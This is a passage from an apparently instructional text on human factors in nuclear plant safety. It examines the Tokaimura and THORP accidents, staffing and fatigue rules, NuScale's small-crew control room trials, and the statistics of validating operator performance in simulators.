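In September 1999, three workers at the Japanese company JCO's uranium processing plant in Tokaimura were preparing a uranium solution for Joyo, an experimental reactor. The uranium was enriched to 18.8 per cent, several times the level in ordinary power reactor fuel. If enough of it collects in a compact shape, it can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, a state called criticality.

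Under the approved procedure, workers dissolved uranium powder in a tank and moved the solution to a buffer column, whose shape prevented criticality. They used nitrogen gas to mix it there before sending a limited amount to a wider precipitation tank. In November 1996, JCO changed the procedure without the regulator's permission so that workers could dissolve the powder in steel buckets. They did so several times before the accident, according to the IAEA's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission Following the Accident* (1999).

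In September 1999 the workers poured the solution from a bucket straight into the precipitation tank, which even JCO's revised procedure did not allow. The tank's limit was one batch, containing 2.4 kilograms of uranium. They added four batches on 29 September and three more the next morning, for a total of about 16.6 kilograms. At around 10:35 the solution reached criticality, and the alarms sounded.

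The chain reaction continued for about 20 hours, until employees drained the water from the tank's cooling jacket, which had been reflecting neutrons back into the solution. The authorities evacuated 161 people and advised about 310,000 to stay indoors. One of the three workers died that December, and another the following April.

The failed safety argument relied on both the batch limit and the shape of the equipment to prevent criticality. Once the workers bypassed the column, only the batch limit protected the precipitation tank, and that limit depended entirely on people. The Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999) found that the licensing review had concentrated on the equipment and had not examined the work procedure in detail.

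Task analysis would probably have revealed the danger if the analyst had done more than read the approved procedure. The workers had to produce a uniform lot of about 40 litres containing 14.5 kilograms of uranium, about six times the batch limit. Anyone who compared the lot with the limit could have asked how the workers would mix six batches evenly without putting them in one vessel, and noticed that a wide tank with a stirrer stood nearby. Watching the work before 1999 would also have revealed the buckets, but perhaps not the use of the precipitation tank, since the IAEA does not report whether workers had mixed solution there before.

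The accident also shows how a violation and a mistake can combine. The workers knew they were departing from the procedure, but the Nuclear Safety Commission concluded that the underlying cause was a lack of awareness of the criticality risk. JCO had not set clear training requirements, and its own written instructions, which told workers to dissolve the powder in a bucket, already broke the licence.

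The village's mayor also departed from procedure that afternoon. He recommended evacuation without waiting for advice from the central and prefectural governments, but the investigators later judged that he was right.

### The THORP leak, 2005

On 20 April 2005, a camera inspection at THORP found about 83,000 litres of highly radioactive liquid on the floor of a sealed concrete cell. The liquid contained about 22 tonnes of nuclear fuel, mostly uranium, with around 160 kilograms of plutonium. A pipe had broken where it joined a suspended tank, probably because the tank's swaying had weakened the metal. The leak stayed inside the cell, and nobody was hurt. The operator, British Nuclear Group Sellafield Limited, later pleaded guilty to breaching its site licence and paid a £500,000 fine. THORP did not receive permission to restart until January 2007.

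According to the safety case, staff would detect such a leak within a few days. The leak had begun before 28 August 2004, at least eight months before staff looked for it. They looked because the plant's uranium accounts, which were not designed to detect leaks, did not balance.

The claim relied on a level gauge in the sump and on regular samples of its liquid. The gauge had been in low alarm for 85 per cent of its operating time since 2000. It failed to register the leak because its float had stuck. Livens and Bodel report that tapping the tube made it read correctly. An earlier company inquiry had blamed a wrongly set air flow. According to the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005), that inquiry counted more than 100 spurious alarms between July 2004 and March 2005, of which operators investigated two.

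The samples were supposed to be quarterly, but the sampling equipment often brought up no liquid from one of the cell's two sumps, and most of the time staff did not follow this up. Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*, an account of the official investigation, lists three results that should have raised the alarm:

| Date | Sump | Uranium (grams per litre) |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2004 | Buffer | 50 |
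| 26 November 2004 | Feed clarification | 9 |
| 24 February 2005 | Feed clarification | 60 |

The liquid should have contained no uranium, but nobody acted on any of these results. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the company's inquiry found that staff might have recognised the leak about seven months earlier if they had questioned abnormal results and followed the sampling procedures. Many of them believed a serious leak was not credible in such a modern plant. They also trusted the sump alarm to warn them of one, although they had become used to ignoring it.

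Task analysis could have shown that the detection claim was weak, although it could not have predicted the broken pipe, which was an engineering failure. A walkthrough would have shown how hard it was to top up the sump, and the sampling records contained failures going back to 1995. An analyst studying the gauge's maintenance would have found that technicians tested its calibration and pressure response but did not have to check the float.

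Analysts working from the planned procedures before THORP opened in 1994 could not have observed habits that staff had yet to form. The company had another opportunity in 1998, when a smaller leak at the plant led to 28 recommendations, most of them about monitoring the sumps. It kept no formal record of how far staff had carried them out, and regulators later found that few had been effective. A government statement in Hansard (1980) described an earlier leak at Windscale, as part of Sellafield was then known, where staff had not complied with requirements for emptying a sump.

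### Enforcing the rule or changing the task

One response to such cases is to enforce compliance more strictly. In the HALES investigation, ONR argued that a formal caution would deter others in an industry that demands scrupulous care. The US Department of Energy responded to THORP by stressing vigilance and strong operating discipline. At Tokaimura, the investigators recommended unannounced inspections and stricter control over the movement of nuclear material.

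This position is strongest where a rule protects against a danger workers cannot see. A solution just below criticality looks the same as a perfectly safe one, and a shortcut that has worked several times may seem harmless until it kills someone. Enforcement also matters when managers tolerate violations, because staff soon learn which rules they can ignore.

Others take frequent departures as evidence that the task or the rule is badly designed. At THORP, disciplining an operator for leaving the gauge in alarm would not have made the sump easier to fill. The safety case treated only the high alarm as significant, so supervisors had some reason to think the low one could wait. Punishment can also lead people to hide violations. The chairman of the Tokaimura investigation warned that overly strict responsibility leads to cover-ups, and that tighter surveillance damages morale. He did not claim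 to have solved either problem.

How often a rule is broken is a reasonable guide to which response should come first. Changing a clear rule may achieve little if one experienced manager broke it once, without any evident pressure. But if every shift breaks it, the licensee should assume that something about the job is wrong and find out what, preferably without threatening the people who can explain it.

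However, a rule can be sound even when the task is badly designed. The 2.4-kilogram limit at Tokaimura was essential, and relaxing it to suit the workers would have been disastrous. The fault lay in asking the workers to produce a much larger uniform lot with equipment that made this inconvenient. The Nuclear Safety Commission recommended limiting the volume of vessels as well as the mass of uranium, so that safety would depend less on workers following rules. It also wanted designers to consider how easy equipment is to use and how people might misuse it.

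Redesign can take years, and in the meantime the licensee has to decide what it can still claim in its safety case. Under the compliance condition in paragraph 633 of the SAPs, THORP's operator should have stopped relying on the sump samples once staff regularly failed to obtain them. It could then have found another way to detect leaks, or stopped feeding the tank until it had one.

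## Staffing, workload and fatigue

A crew that intends to follow the procedure can still be too small, too busy or too tired to do so. A licensee that credits operators with starting feed and bleed assumes that competent people will be in the control room then, that nothing more urgent will occupy them, and that they will be alert enough to recognise the fault. An analyst who studies feed and bleed alone may show that two operators need eight minutes for it but overlook their other tasks.

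The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects licensees to use task analysis to set staffing levels for accidents as well as normal operation. Under paragraph 452 of its Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs), the licensee should analyse the workload of the people who perform claimed actions and show that the workload is reasonably achievable. Where practicable, it should do this during inactive commissioning, when staff test the plant before any radioactive material arrives, and again during periodic safety reviews and emergency exercises. Principle EHF.12 adds controls on fatigue, stress, alcohol and drugs.

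ONR's *Staffing Levels and Task Organisation* (2023), which gives inspectors more detail, defines the minimum staff complement as the number of qualified workers who must be present at all times for safe operation and an adequate emergency response. A companion guide, ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025), covers the wider organisation that a licensee needs to manage safety. Under Licence Condition 36, which applies to both, a licensee must assess any change to its staffing that may affect safety, and ONR can order it to stop the change.

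### Deriving a minimum

The analyst starts with the scenario that needs the most people. ONR warns that this may not be the accident with the worst consequences, because a less dangerous fault with no clear procedure can require more decisions. Analysing several scenarios and comparing their peak and total demands is safer.

For each scenario, the analyst gives every person a row on a timeline and marks when each task occupies them, including supervision and phone calls. The timeline should cover field operators, radiation protection technicians, maintenance and stores staff, engineers and managers, as well as the control room crew. A technician with both mechanical and electrical skills still gets only one row, because they cannot do both jobs at once.

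Suppose a fault requires three actions, and each needs the same two operators, one to work the controls and the other to read out the procedure and check the work. The safety case can claim manual action from minute 31, and all three actions must be complete by minute 41 (the figures are invented).

| Action | Minutes needed | Finished if it is the only action | Finished if the pair does all three in turn |
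|---|---|---|---|
| Start feed and bleed | 8 | Minute 39 | Minute 39 |
| Connect backup power for the instruments | 5 | Minute 36 | Minute 44 |
| Isolate a leaking steam line | 4 | Minute 35 | Minute 48 |

Each of the three actions would pass a separate task analysis, but together they take 17 minutes, and the pair has 10. Changing the order does not help.

With a second pair of operators, one pair could start feed and bleed while the other did the remaining two actions and finished at minute 40, only one minute before the deadline. This plan fails if any of the four is ill or injured, so the licensee could add a fifth operator as cover. It could also automate feed and bleed and have one pair do the rest, but the margin would still be only one minute. Automating two of the three actions would leave a much larger margin.

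If a storm cuts off power to two reactors on the same site, both may need the same four operators at once. Each reactor's safety case could look sound on its own even though the site would be four people short. Under the SAPs, accident plans should therefore cover events at several facilities and describe how the site will share its staff.

The licensee also needs enough staff to meet the minimum despite ordinary absence. Covering five posts (four operators and a supervisor) around the clock takes 840 hours a week. If people work 36 hours a week and spend a fifth of that on leave, sickness and training, the licensee needs about 30 of them. With 24, each would have to work about six extra hours a week. A shortage like this probably appears first as overtime, which ONR lists as a warning sign, along with maintenance backlogs and high sick leave.

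### Measuring workload

The simplest measure of workload is occupancy, the time a person's tasks take divided by the time available. In the example, each operator has 17 minutes of work in a 10-minute window, an occupancy of 170 per cent. Averaging the same work over 34 minutes would give 50 per cent, which sounds comfortable, but the crew would still miss the deadline.

Some analysts treat an occupancy range such as 50 to 80 per cent as acceptable. ONR says that these ranges have no empirical basis, and that less than 50 per cent might be a more reasonable expectation for a task that needs high vigilance. Occupancy also measures thinking poorly, because an operator staring at a screen to understand a fault may look idle on the timeline.

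NASA-TLX, a questionnaire from the American space agency, measures how the work feels. After a scenario, people rate its mental, physical and time demands, their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did. The ratings can reveal strain that a timeline doesn't show. But people give them from memory, and no particular score marks the point where a crew starts to fail. A crew that has confidently misdiagnosed a fault might report a low workload because it sees no problem to solve. The scores are therefore useful only alongside a record of what the crew did.

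### Too little to do

An operator at a highly automated plant has too little work most of the time. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention seriously weakens any claim that someone will notice a rare change on a quiet display. ONR prefers 8-hour shifts to 12-hour shifts for work that is monotonous or needs constant vigilance, and notes that breaks of 5 to 15 minutes every hour or two may help maintain performance. With a break every two hours, an operator whose attention fades after half an hour would still wait another 90 minutes for one.

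Adding staff may not help much either, because a second person watching the same uneventful display is likely to lose attention too. That is another reason to rely on an alarm instead.

### Fatigue, shift length and time of day

Tired people concentrate less well, remember less, make poorer decisions and react more slowly. The main number in ONR's guide comes from a 2001 NRC paper on fatigue at nuclear plants. The paper cited studies from a broad range of industries which suggest that working more than 12 hours per shift can raise the probability of human error to more than two or three times normal. Control room crews check one another's work and follow detailed procedures, so the multiplier for them could be quite different. The published figure seems good enough for testing whether a safety case depends on a rested crew, but not for calculating a precise HEP.

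Fatigue can also affect everyone on a shift at once. Suppose an operator and a checker each miss a closed valve once in 100 times, independently, so both miss it once in 10,000. If tiredness triples each person's probability of error, both miss it nine times in 10,000. This is another example of indirect dependence, and an analyst who adjusts only one person's error probability will underestimate how often the double check fails.

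ONR advises licensees to avoid planning safety-critical work between 2 a.m. and 6 a.m. or towards the end of a long shift. It suggests no more than three scheduled night shifts in a row, because risk rises over successive nights while people become less able to notice their own decline. Shifts should rotate forwards, from mornings to afternoons to nights, which studies associate with better sleep. This advice helps with planned maintenance, but a reactor can lose its feedwater at 4 a.m., so a claim for feed and bleed has to hold for the crew on duty then.

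American plants have legal limits on working hours, in section 26.205 of the NRC's regulations.

| | ONR guidance | US limits |
|---|---|---|
| Length of shift | Avoid scheduling more than 12 hours, including handover | 16 hours of work in any 24 |
| Rest between shifts | 11 hours | 10 hours, or 8 when a crew changes schedule |
| Longer rest | For example, 48 hours after two or more consecutive nights | 34 hours in any 9 days |
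| Weekly hours | Consistent with the Working Time Regulations, which normally cap the average at 48 | 72 hours in any 7 days |

The ONR column describes a good roster and leaves the licensee to justify departures from it, while the NRC column gives limits that a plant may exceed only with a waiver or under an exception. Most American shifts are presumably well below the NRC's limit on shift length, but that limit is four hours above the length beyond which the NRC's own paper reported a marked rise in error.

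A rule proposed by the NRC (2026) would loosen the American rules on working hours. Plants could use alternative controls for up to 60 days, without the waivers or exemptions they now need, when a storm, an epidemic or a failure of local infrastructure keeps staff on site. The NRC modelled these controls on those it allowed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some flexibility is unavoidable if relief crews cannot reach the plant, but a severe storm can also cut off the plant's power, so staff might be most tired when a credited action is most likely to be needed.

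The NRC would also stop requiring annual fatigue reports. It argues that waivers have been few and have declined since the limits took effect in 2009, and that inspectors could still examine each plant's records. However, the annual reports revealed that decline, and a reversal would be harder to spot without them. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes a rule on reactor test data, finalised on 22 October, as the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations under the executive order that also prompted the fatigue proposal. The fatigue proposal was therefore probably still open then.

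The same proposal would reduce random drug and alcohol testing for most employees, though not for those in critical safety or security roles. American plants reported that 1,174 workers failed such tests in 2025, the highest total in five years (Moltzen, 2026, *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations*). Without the number of people tested, the total does not show how often workers are impaired on duty. The tests also don't detect lack of sleep, so supervisors still have to watch for people who are unfit and have replacements available.

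### One crew, twelve reactors

These assumptions are harder to justify for small modular reactors, because one crew may run several of them. US rules require a licensed operator at the controls of each fuelled reactor, and their staffing table does not cover control rooms that run more than two reactors. NuScale designed a plant with up to 12 reactors and in 2015 proposed to run them all with six licensed operators.

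NuScale tested its six-operator plan on a simulator in August 2016. Nuclear Engineering International reported that two crews each worked through three scenarios chosen for high workload and risk, and that the NRC audited one of the two weeks of testing. The NRC accepted the plan. The division of work was less clear on paper, and a member of the NRC's advisory committee said many members had found it confusing.

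NuScale's later control room staffing plan (2021) cut the crew from six to three: one reactor operator and two senior operators, one of whom would serve as both shift manager and control room supervisor. It also removed the shift technical advisor, an engineer the NRC had required on shift after Three Mile Island to give the crew independent advice.

Two crews tested the smaller team size in three new scenarios. One led to reactor core damage that no crew action could prevent. The second combined a serious event at one reactor with further events at another. The third affected all the reactors at once, so the crew had to shut them down by hand. NuScale added automation failures to increase the workload. The operators had taken part in earlier trials and received 30 more hours of simulator training, but only 3 of the 20 test events had appeared in that training.

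The crews completed every task except one administrative task, which had no deadline and which they reasonably set aside to deal with a fault. Average NASA-TLX workload scores for the three positions ranged from 10 to 28 out of 100. The highest single score was 80, for a supervisor's frustration in the scenario with unavoidable core damage. Scores for awareness of the plant's condition averaged 97 per cent.

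In May 2021, the NRC accepted the plan as a basis for future licence applications, on several conditions:

- The safety case credits no operator action in design basis events.
- Only two human actions are important to risk, and one operator can easily recognise and complete them from the control room.
- The displays keep the features that helped the crews, such as automatic monitoring of safety functions with links to procedures.

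The plan also assumes that the three operators have no firefighting or medical duties, that someone else handles calls to outside agencies, and that refuelling is directed from elsewhere. An applicant that changes any of these assumptions has to reassess the workload.

These results are reassuring about overload, but two crews and three scenarios are a small sample. The scenarios were also deliberately busy, so they provide little evidence about whether three people would stay alert through a quiet night with 12 automated reactors. Every test began with all three operators in the control room, although the plan allows one of them to be elsewhere on site. The NRC reasoned that the other two could manage because the plant needs so little from them. That is reasonable for this design, but the argument would not apply to a plant that credits feed and bleed.

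When NuScale removed the advisor, it reassigned or eliminated the role's 32 tasks. The second senior operator now gives the supervisor independent advice, but also helps run the reactors, using the same displays and with similar training. That operator therefore seems more likely than a separate engineer to share a mistaken diagnosis. The NRC accepted the arrangement because the crew would have time to call for help.

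NuScale's newer design, the US460, has up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each, while the simulator in the staffing tests represented 50-megawatt reactors. The NRC approved the US460 in May 2025. According to the NRC's safety evaluation, its staff found the process for designing the control room acceptable, although the human factors design was not yet complete. A company that wants to run the newer reactors with three operators will have to show that the extra power has not created new tasks for the operators.

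## Validating operator performance in simulators

A licensee can predict from task analysis and workload estimates that a crew will start feed and bleed in time. To test the prediction, it needs to observe real operators handling a realistic fault. Boiling a real reactor's steam generators dry would be too dangerous, so crews work in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room and models how the plant would respond.

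### Verification and validation

Verification comes before validation and doesn't require simulating a fault. Inspectors who follow ONR's *Human Factors Integration (HFI)* (2023) look for both task verification and design verification. For feed and bleed, task verification would include checking that every feedwater line has a flow reading precise enough for the crew to tell a trickle from no flow. Design verification would cover the size of the labels and whether a red symbol means the same thing on every screen. In NUREG-0711 (revision 3, 2012), the NRC also asks engineers to record displays that no task needs, because they can distract operators.

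Validation tests whether crews achieve the goal with the resources they have. A control room can pass verification but fail validation if, for example, every reading is correct but each is on a different screen, and the crew runs out of time moving between them.

*Nuclear Power Plants Main Control-Room* (IEC, 1995), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers verification and validation of both the division of functions and the complete control room. Integrated system validation tests the complete system, including people and procedures. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) sets out a method and review criteria for the NRC. The NRC's references also include IEEE 845, a guide to evaluating how people and systems perform together.

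### Preparing the trials

A licensee cannot test every fault, so it has to choose a sample. Under NUREG-0711, the sample includes every human action the analysis identified as important and the accident sequences that contribute most to risk. It also includes tasks that caused trouble at earlier plants and some that no procedure fully covers. In one of the NRC's examples, a steam generator tube ruptures while the radiation monitors that would normally reveal it are broken. The remaining signs are slight changes in pressure and level that could have other causes.

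Some scenarios should include difficult conditions, such as a burst of alarms after a long quiet period, a night shift or poor lighting. The NRC warns against filling the sample with textbook accidents, scenarios that are easy to set up, or scenarios the licensee expects to go well.

The licensee then writes a script for each scenario. The script specifies the plant's initial state, what fails and when, how many operators are present, and when the trial ends. It also covers what testers will say when they play people outside the control room, because a tester playing a field operator could otherwise give away the diagnosis over the phone. If a real field operator would have to put on protective clothing, the tester has to wait that long before reporting back.

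The crews should be licensed operators, not instructors or engineers, and should vary in age and experience as the plant's staff would. NUREG-0711 rules out members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews chosen because they perform well. The crews train as plant staff would until their performance stops improving, but they do not practise the test scenarios. Each crew gets a similar mix of scenarios, in varying order. The NRC advises against assigning scenarios at random, because with only a few crews, one crew could get most of the hard ones by chance.

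The licensee specifies its measures and pass criteria in the test plan. If it set them afterwards, it could choose criteria its crews had already met. A criterion can come from an engineering requirement, from the performance of an existing control room or of many earlier ones, or from expert judgement. For feed and bleed, a licensee might choose these:

| Measure | What the testers record | Use |
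|---|---|---|
| Plant performance | Whether water covers the core throughout | Pass or fail |
| Time | When injection is running with both relief valves open | Pass or fail, against the last useful moment |
| Errors | Steps the crew missed, and actions that it did not need to take | Diagnosis of problems |
| Awareness | The crew's account of which feedwater sources remain, compared with the simulator's record | Diagnosis of problems |
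| Workload | Ratings after the scenario | Diagnosis of problems |

The diagnostic measures can reveal problems even when a crew passes. For example, a crew might start feed and bleed in time but wrongly believe that a feedwater pump is still running, which could lead the crew to stop feed and bleed too early.

The licensee records each shortfall as a "human engineering discrepancy". If a crew misses a pass criterion, the licensee has to resolve the discrepancy before the NRC accepts the design. It can justify leaving some minor discrepancies uncorrected, but only after considering their combined effect, since several small faults on one panel may together mislead an operator. It normally checks a correction with the method that found the problem, so it tests corrections to problems found in simulator trials in the simulator again.

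### NuScale's trials in 2018

NuScale ran an integrated system validation of its 12-reactor control room two years after its first staffing trial. *Operating Crew Performance with Advanced Technologies* (Tovar and Bowman, 2020) describes the validation, which used three crews and 12 full-scope scenarios, with six operators running the plant. NuScale had hired operators for the validation, and they had nine weeks of lectures, then ten weeks in which each crew completed 36 simulator sessions.

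In one scenario, the crew had to shut down the reactors and leave the control room, but one reactor failed to shut down. The operators shut it down from a second station. NuScale imitated this station by switching off the simulator screens that the real one would lack.

The crews met every pass criterion except one. In one scenario, both crews tested failed to declare the correct level of emergency within the required 15 minutes. NuScale first rated this as its most serious kind of discrepancy, then downgraded it, arguing that features of the test had contributed to the failures and that the reactors had stayed safe. According to *Audit Summary Report for the Regulatory Audit of NuScale Power, LLC* (Chowdhury, 2019), NRC staff worried that in a worse accident operators might not carry out the emergency plan as required. After checking that the displays contained the necessary information,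 the staff ruled out the design as the cause and accepted better training as the remedy.

Nobody tested that remedy. The NRC reasoned that a second trial would show little because the same crews would know what it was about, and that training had worked for this problem at existing plants. Both points are fair, but the claim still lacks a successful trial under those conditions. The future owner of a plant would have to provide one using its own crews.

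The NRC audited 22 discrepancies, nine from the simulator trials and the rest from verification. In one of the minor ones, operators wanted the display for an automatic sequence to show all its steps instead of only the current one. Chowdhury reports that in a sample of eight resolved discrepancies, NuScale had declined to follow a recommendation only once, with good reason, and had changed the displays, training or procedures for the others. One retest used two operators instead of five and stopped once they had used the altered display, which seems reasonable for a small change.

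The auditors also questioned how NuScale compared the time crews took with the time available. The company used ratios, which can mislead for short tasks. A crew that uses 80 per cent of the available time has 12 minutes to spare if it had an hour, but only 24 seconds if it had two minutes. NuScale replied that very few of the actions were that short, and that safety did not depend on them.

NuScale's observers were less independent than the NRC's guide, NUREG-0711, recommends. The guide excludes anyone who has worked on the design, but NuScale included some designers because few outsiders understood such a novel plant. The NRC accepted this in its safety evaluation of the design, *Human Factors Engineering*, because NuScale added independent observers, kept their original notes and used objective criteria for the most serious discrepancies. If an independent observer disagreed with the others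 about a comment, NuScale's senior operations managers reviewed it. This safeguard is weak because those managers presumably wanted the design approved.

### What a run of successes proves

ONR describes integrated system validation as the final demonstration that a system's reliability meets its targets. Trials can demonstrate this for a modest target, but not for error probabilities as low as those safety cases often claim.

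Let p be the chance that a crew fails at a task, and suppose that n crews attempt it independently. The chance that they all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value at which a clean run would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For eight crews, 0.05^(1/8) is about 0.69, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.31. If crews failed 31 per cent of the time, all eight would still succeed in about one in 20 sets of trials.

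| Crews, all successful | Highest failure probability consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The last row shows that a claim of 0.001 needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one crew failed, the licensee would need about 4,700. A plant with six crews would have to put each of them through the same scenario 500 times, and after the first few they would know what was coming. The trials would no longer be independent, so the formula would not apply. Adding up successes from different scenarios does not solve the problem, because a crew that can evacuate the control room may still hesitate over feed and bleed.

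However, eight successes rule out a very poor design. If half of all crews failed, all eight would succeed in only one of 256 sets of trials. But all eight would succeed 92 per cent of the time if the failure probability were 0.01, and 99 per cent of the time if it were 0.001, so the result hardly helps an analyst choose between those two values.

Trials are also good at finding common problems. Suppose a confusing display causes one crew in five to make an error. The chance of seeing that error at least once is 36 per cent with two crews and 83 per cent with eight. If the display causes only one crew in 100 to make the error, the chance with eight crews is 8 per cent.

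It takes far fewer trials to learn something from failures than from successes. Both NuScale crews missed the emergency declaration, which by the same kind of calculation implies a failure probability of at least 22 per cent in those conditions, at 95 per cent confidence. A licensee should therefore be slow to dismiss a failure as an oddity of the test, even after many successes elsewhere.

To justify a low error probability, the licensee has to rely on analysis and use simulator trials to check the assumptions behind it. The NRC wants licensees to make these checks before they finalise the numbers in their probabilistic analysis. The HEART example for feed and bleed gave a failure probability of 0.023. Supporting that figure directly from trials would take about 130 crews, all of them successful. Trials with eight crews could still show whether operators were as short of time as the analyst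 assumed. If three of the crews hesitated before opening the relief valves, the analyst should probably increase the allowance for unfamiliarity, even if all eight finished in time.

### Combining tests from different stages

If a licensee tests the control room only after it is complete, correcting a serious problem may be slow and expensive. ONR quotes international guidance that validation should take place before the design is final, to leave time for changes. But a trial of an unfinished control room does not show how crews will perform in the finished one.

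NEA's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2016) records a 2015 workshop where experts discussed how far to trust validation results. Many of them favoured a series of coordinated tests. NEA's *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019) develops the idea, with example stages for the concept, the separate subsystems, the integrated system and the plant in operation. Early tests can cover more scenarios, give the testers practice and let a licensee examine one subsystem under controlled conditions.

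The NEA group decided that licensees should combine the conclusions of each validation stage rather than the data. Its first draft had allowed for combining data, which would let ten successes on a prototype and eight on the final simulator count as 18, but outside experts doubted that this was technically sound. The group's decision seems right, because the design changes between stages and crews are no longer repeating the same trial.

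The conclusions can still support one another. An early test might show that operators understand a new feedwater display, and a later one might show that they find it quickly enough during a fault. *Measurement sufficiency versus completeness*, a paper on modernising control rooms, proposes basing a safety case argument on repeated early evaluations. A licensee might select its most favourable tests, so an inspector would also need to see the failures and what the licensee changed after each one.

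Some of the NEA's experts also objected to counting the operating period as a stage, because that would make it less clear when a regulator could call the system validated. The NEA kept the stage, which fits ONR's advice to continue monitoring performance in service.

### What a simulator leaves out

Crews in a simulator trial expect something to go wrong. In a real plant, a fault may follow months of routine shifts, and the operator may first think that a gauge has failed. Trials therefore probably make detection and diagnosis look faster than they would be in a real plant. Testers can reduce the effect with long quiet periods and false alarms, but the operators still know that someone is watching.

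Training can also resemble the test too closely. According to Tovar and Bowman, NuScale's crews had a week of practice scenarios in the style of the validation, then a final exam that followed its protocols. The crews needed to know how the trials worked, and they need not have seen the test scenarios, but this training would have accustomed them to faults that come at predictable times. A plant's own crews might be less prepared for a fault after a year of ordinary work.

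A simulated accident also has no real consequences for the plant. The NRC lists the absence of conflicts between production and safety among the limitations that licensees may have to document. This matters a great deal for feed and bleed, because a crew reluctant to open a real reactor circuit knows that the instructor can reset a simulated one. Opening the circuit is the step where crews are most likely to delay, so the trial is least realistic there.

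Trial participants may also be unrepresentative, since the operators a vendor recruits may be more experienced or more enthusiastic about new technology than the staff who eventually run the plant. The NRC also notes that participants can distort the results by wanting the design to succeed, trying to please the testers, guessing what the trial is meant to show, or working harder because they are being observed. Testers can add to the distortion by giving unintended hints or judging a favourite design too kindly.

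Finally, the simulator may not match the plant. NuScale had no operating reactor to compare its simulator with, so it relied on engineering analysis and expert judgement. It left out some plant systems because operators do not control them from the control room. Chowdhury records that the NRC's reviewers were uneasy about this reasoning, since such systems can still greatly affect how the plant behaves. NuScale then explained how each omission affected the tests. Some differences make a trial harder, such as two columns in the simulator room that could block an operator's view and would not be in the real control room.

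### Why trials are still the best test of timing

Most of these distortions favour the crew, so a licensee can have more confidence in a failed simulator trial than in a successful one. If well-prepared operators who expect a fault cannot finish in time, ordinary crews are unlikely to do better. In a successful trial, the crew needs to finish with enough time to spare to cover the differences between the simulator and the plant.

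Walkthroughs and expert estimates leave out more than simulator trials do. In a walkthrough, the plant does not change while the operator works, and an expert making an estimate has to imagine how long a crew would spend making sense of the alarms. A simulator trial measures that time, along with interruptions, conversations and mistakes that the crew corrects.

Timing data also give more information per trial than a count of successes. Suppose eight crews complete feed and bleed after 27 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. If the times follow a normal distribution, standard statistical tables give a multiplier of about 3.19 for a sample of eight:

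27 + 3.19 × 4 ≈ 40 minutes

The licensee could then say with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of crews would finish within 40 minutes. If it counted only successes and failures, the same trials would support a success rate of just 69 per cent or more at the same confidence.

The calculation covers only crews that understand the fault. The licensee has to address misdiagnosis separately, with task analysis and with scenarios designed to provoke it.

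For crews that do diagnose the fault, the licensee can test how much the artificial conditions matter. In the invented slow fault, crews had to finish by minute 55. If surprise and reluctance added 10 minutes to the 40, they would still have 5 minutes to spare. In the case with a 41-minute diagnosis, the crew finished at minute 49, so the same delay would make it 4 minutes late. A licensee with so little margin would need to change the task or the plant, because more simulator trials would not remove the doubt.

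## Human factors across the design life of a reactor

If a licensee learns from simulator trials that its crews have almost no time to spare, it may have few ways left to give them more. During design, the designer can make the steam generators hold more water, so that the crew has longer to start feed and bleed. Once the steam generators have been built, the licensee has to automate the action or find a quicker way to do it.

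Principle EHF.1 in the SAPs calls for a systematic approach to human factors throughout a facility's life. Engineers call this approach human factors integration. Under paragraph 444, designers of a new plant should do most of the analysis at the pre-construction safety report stage, while it can still influence the design. After that, they should focus more on verifying the claims.

### Who does what, and when

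ONR's guide to inspectors sets out typical work for each stage.

| Stage | Safety report | Main human factors work | Who the specialists work with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Preliminary | Study similar plants, describe the future staff, outline the crew's role, make a first division of functions | Designers and safety analysts |
| Detailed design | Pre-construction | Analyse tasks and errors, design displays and workspaces, estimate error probabilities | Designers, safety analysts and experienced operators |
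| Construction | None of its own | Check that installers preserve the space people need, develop procedures and training | Contractors and procedure writers |
| Commissioning | Pre-commissioning | Test claimed actions on the finished plant, check noise and lighting, assess workload | The plant's own staff |
| Operation | Periodic reviews | Look for new claims, changed conditions and lessons from events | Operators, maintenance staff and managers |

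Decommissioning has no row in the table because designers should plan for it from the start, for example by leaving room to remove contaminated equipment. The licensee also updates the safety case before dismantling the plant.

ONR expects the human factors lead to have as much authority as the leads of other technical disciplines. It also wants human factors specialists on the design team, because those who work only on the safety case have little influence over design decisions. Operators and maintenance staff bring useful experience to design reviews, but they cannot generally replace specialists. Licensees may hire contractors for the analysis, and often do because Britain is short of specialists, but they must understand the work well enough to challenge it.

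Some of the mistakes specialists look for are simple. Designers often check access by placing a computer-generated figure beside the equipment. If the software has only one standard figure, a space can look adequate even though a larger person in protective clothing would not fit. Older plants have a related problem, because British people are larger now than when those plants were designed.

### From assumption to evidence

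Companies often keep their record of assumptions in what ONR calls a human factors issues and assumptions register. Suppose the claim for feed and bleed assumes that the reactor operator can hear the supervisor's instruction while alarms are sounding. The entry might develop like this:

1. At the concept stage, an analyst records the assumption, the claim that depends on it and the person who will check it.
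2. During detailed design, the acoustic engineers receive a maximum noise level for the control room.
3. During construction, an inspector confirms that contractors have fitted the specified ventilation and sound insulation.
4. During commissioning, engineers measure the noise with everything running, and a crew tries out the instructions.

If the room is too loud, the company has to reassess the claim. It might provide headsets or quieter alarms and then test again. The company cannot fully confirm some conditions, including noise, until all the plant's systems are running together, so an assumption from the concept stage may remain unconfirmed for years.

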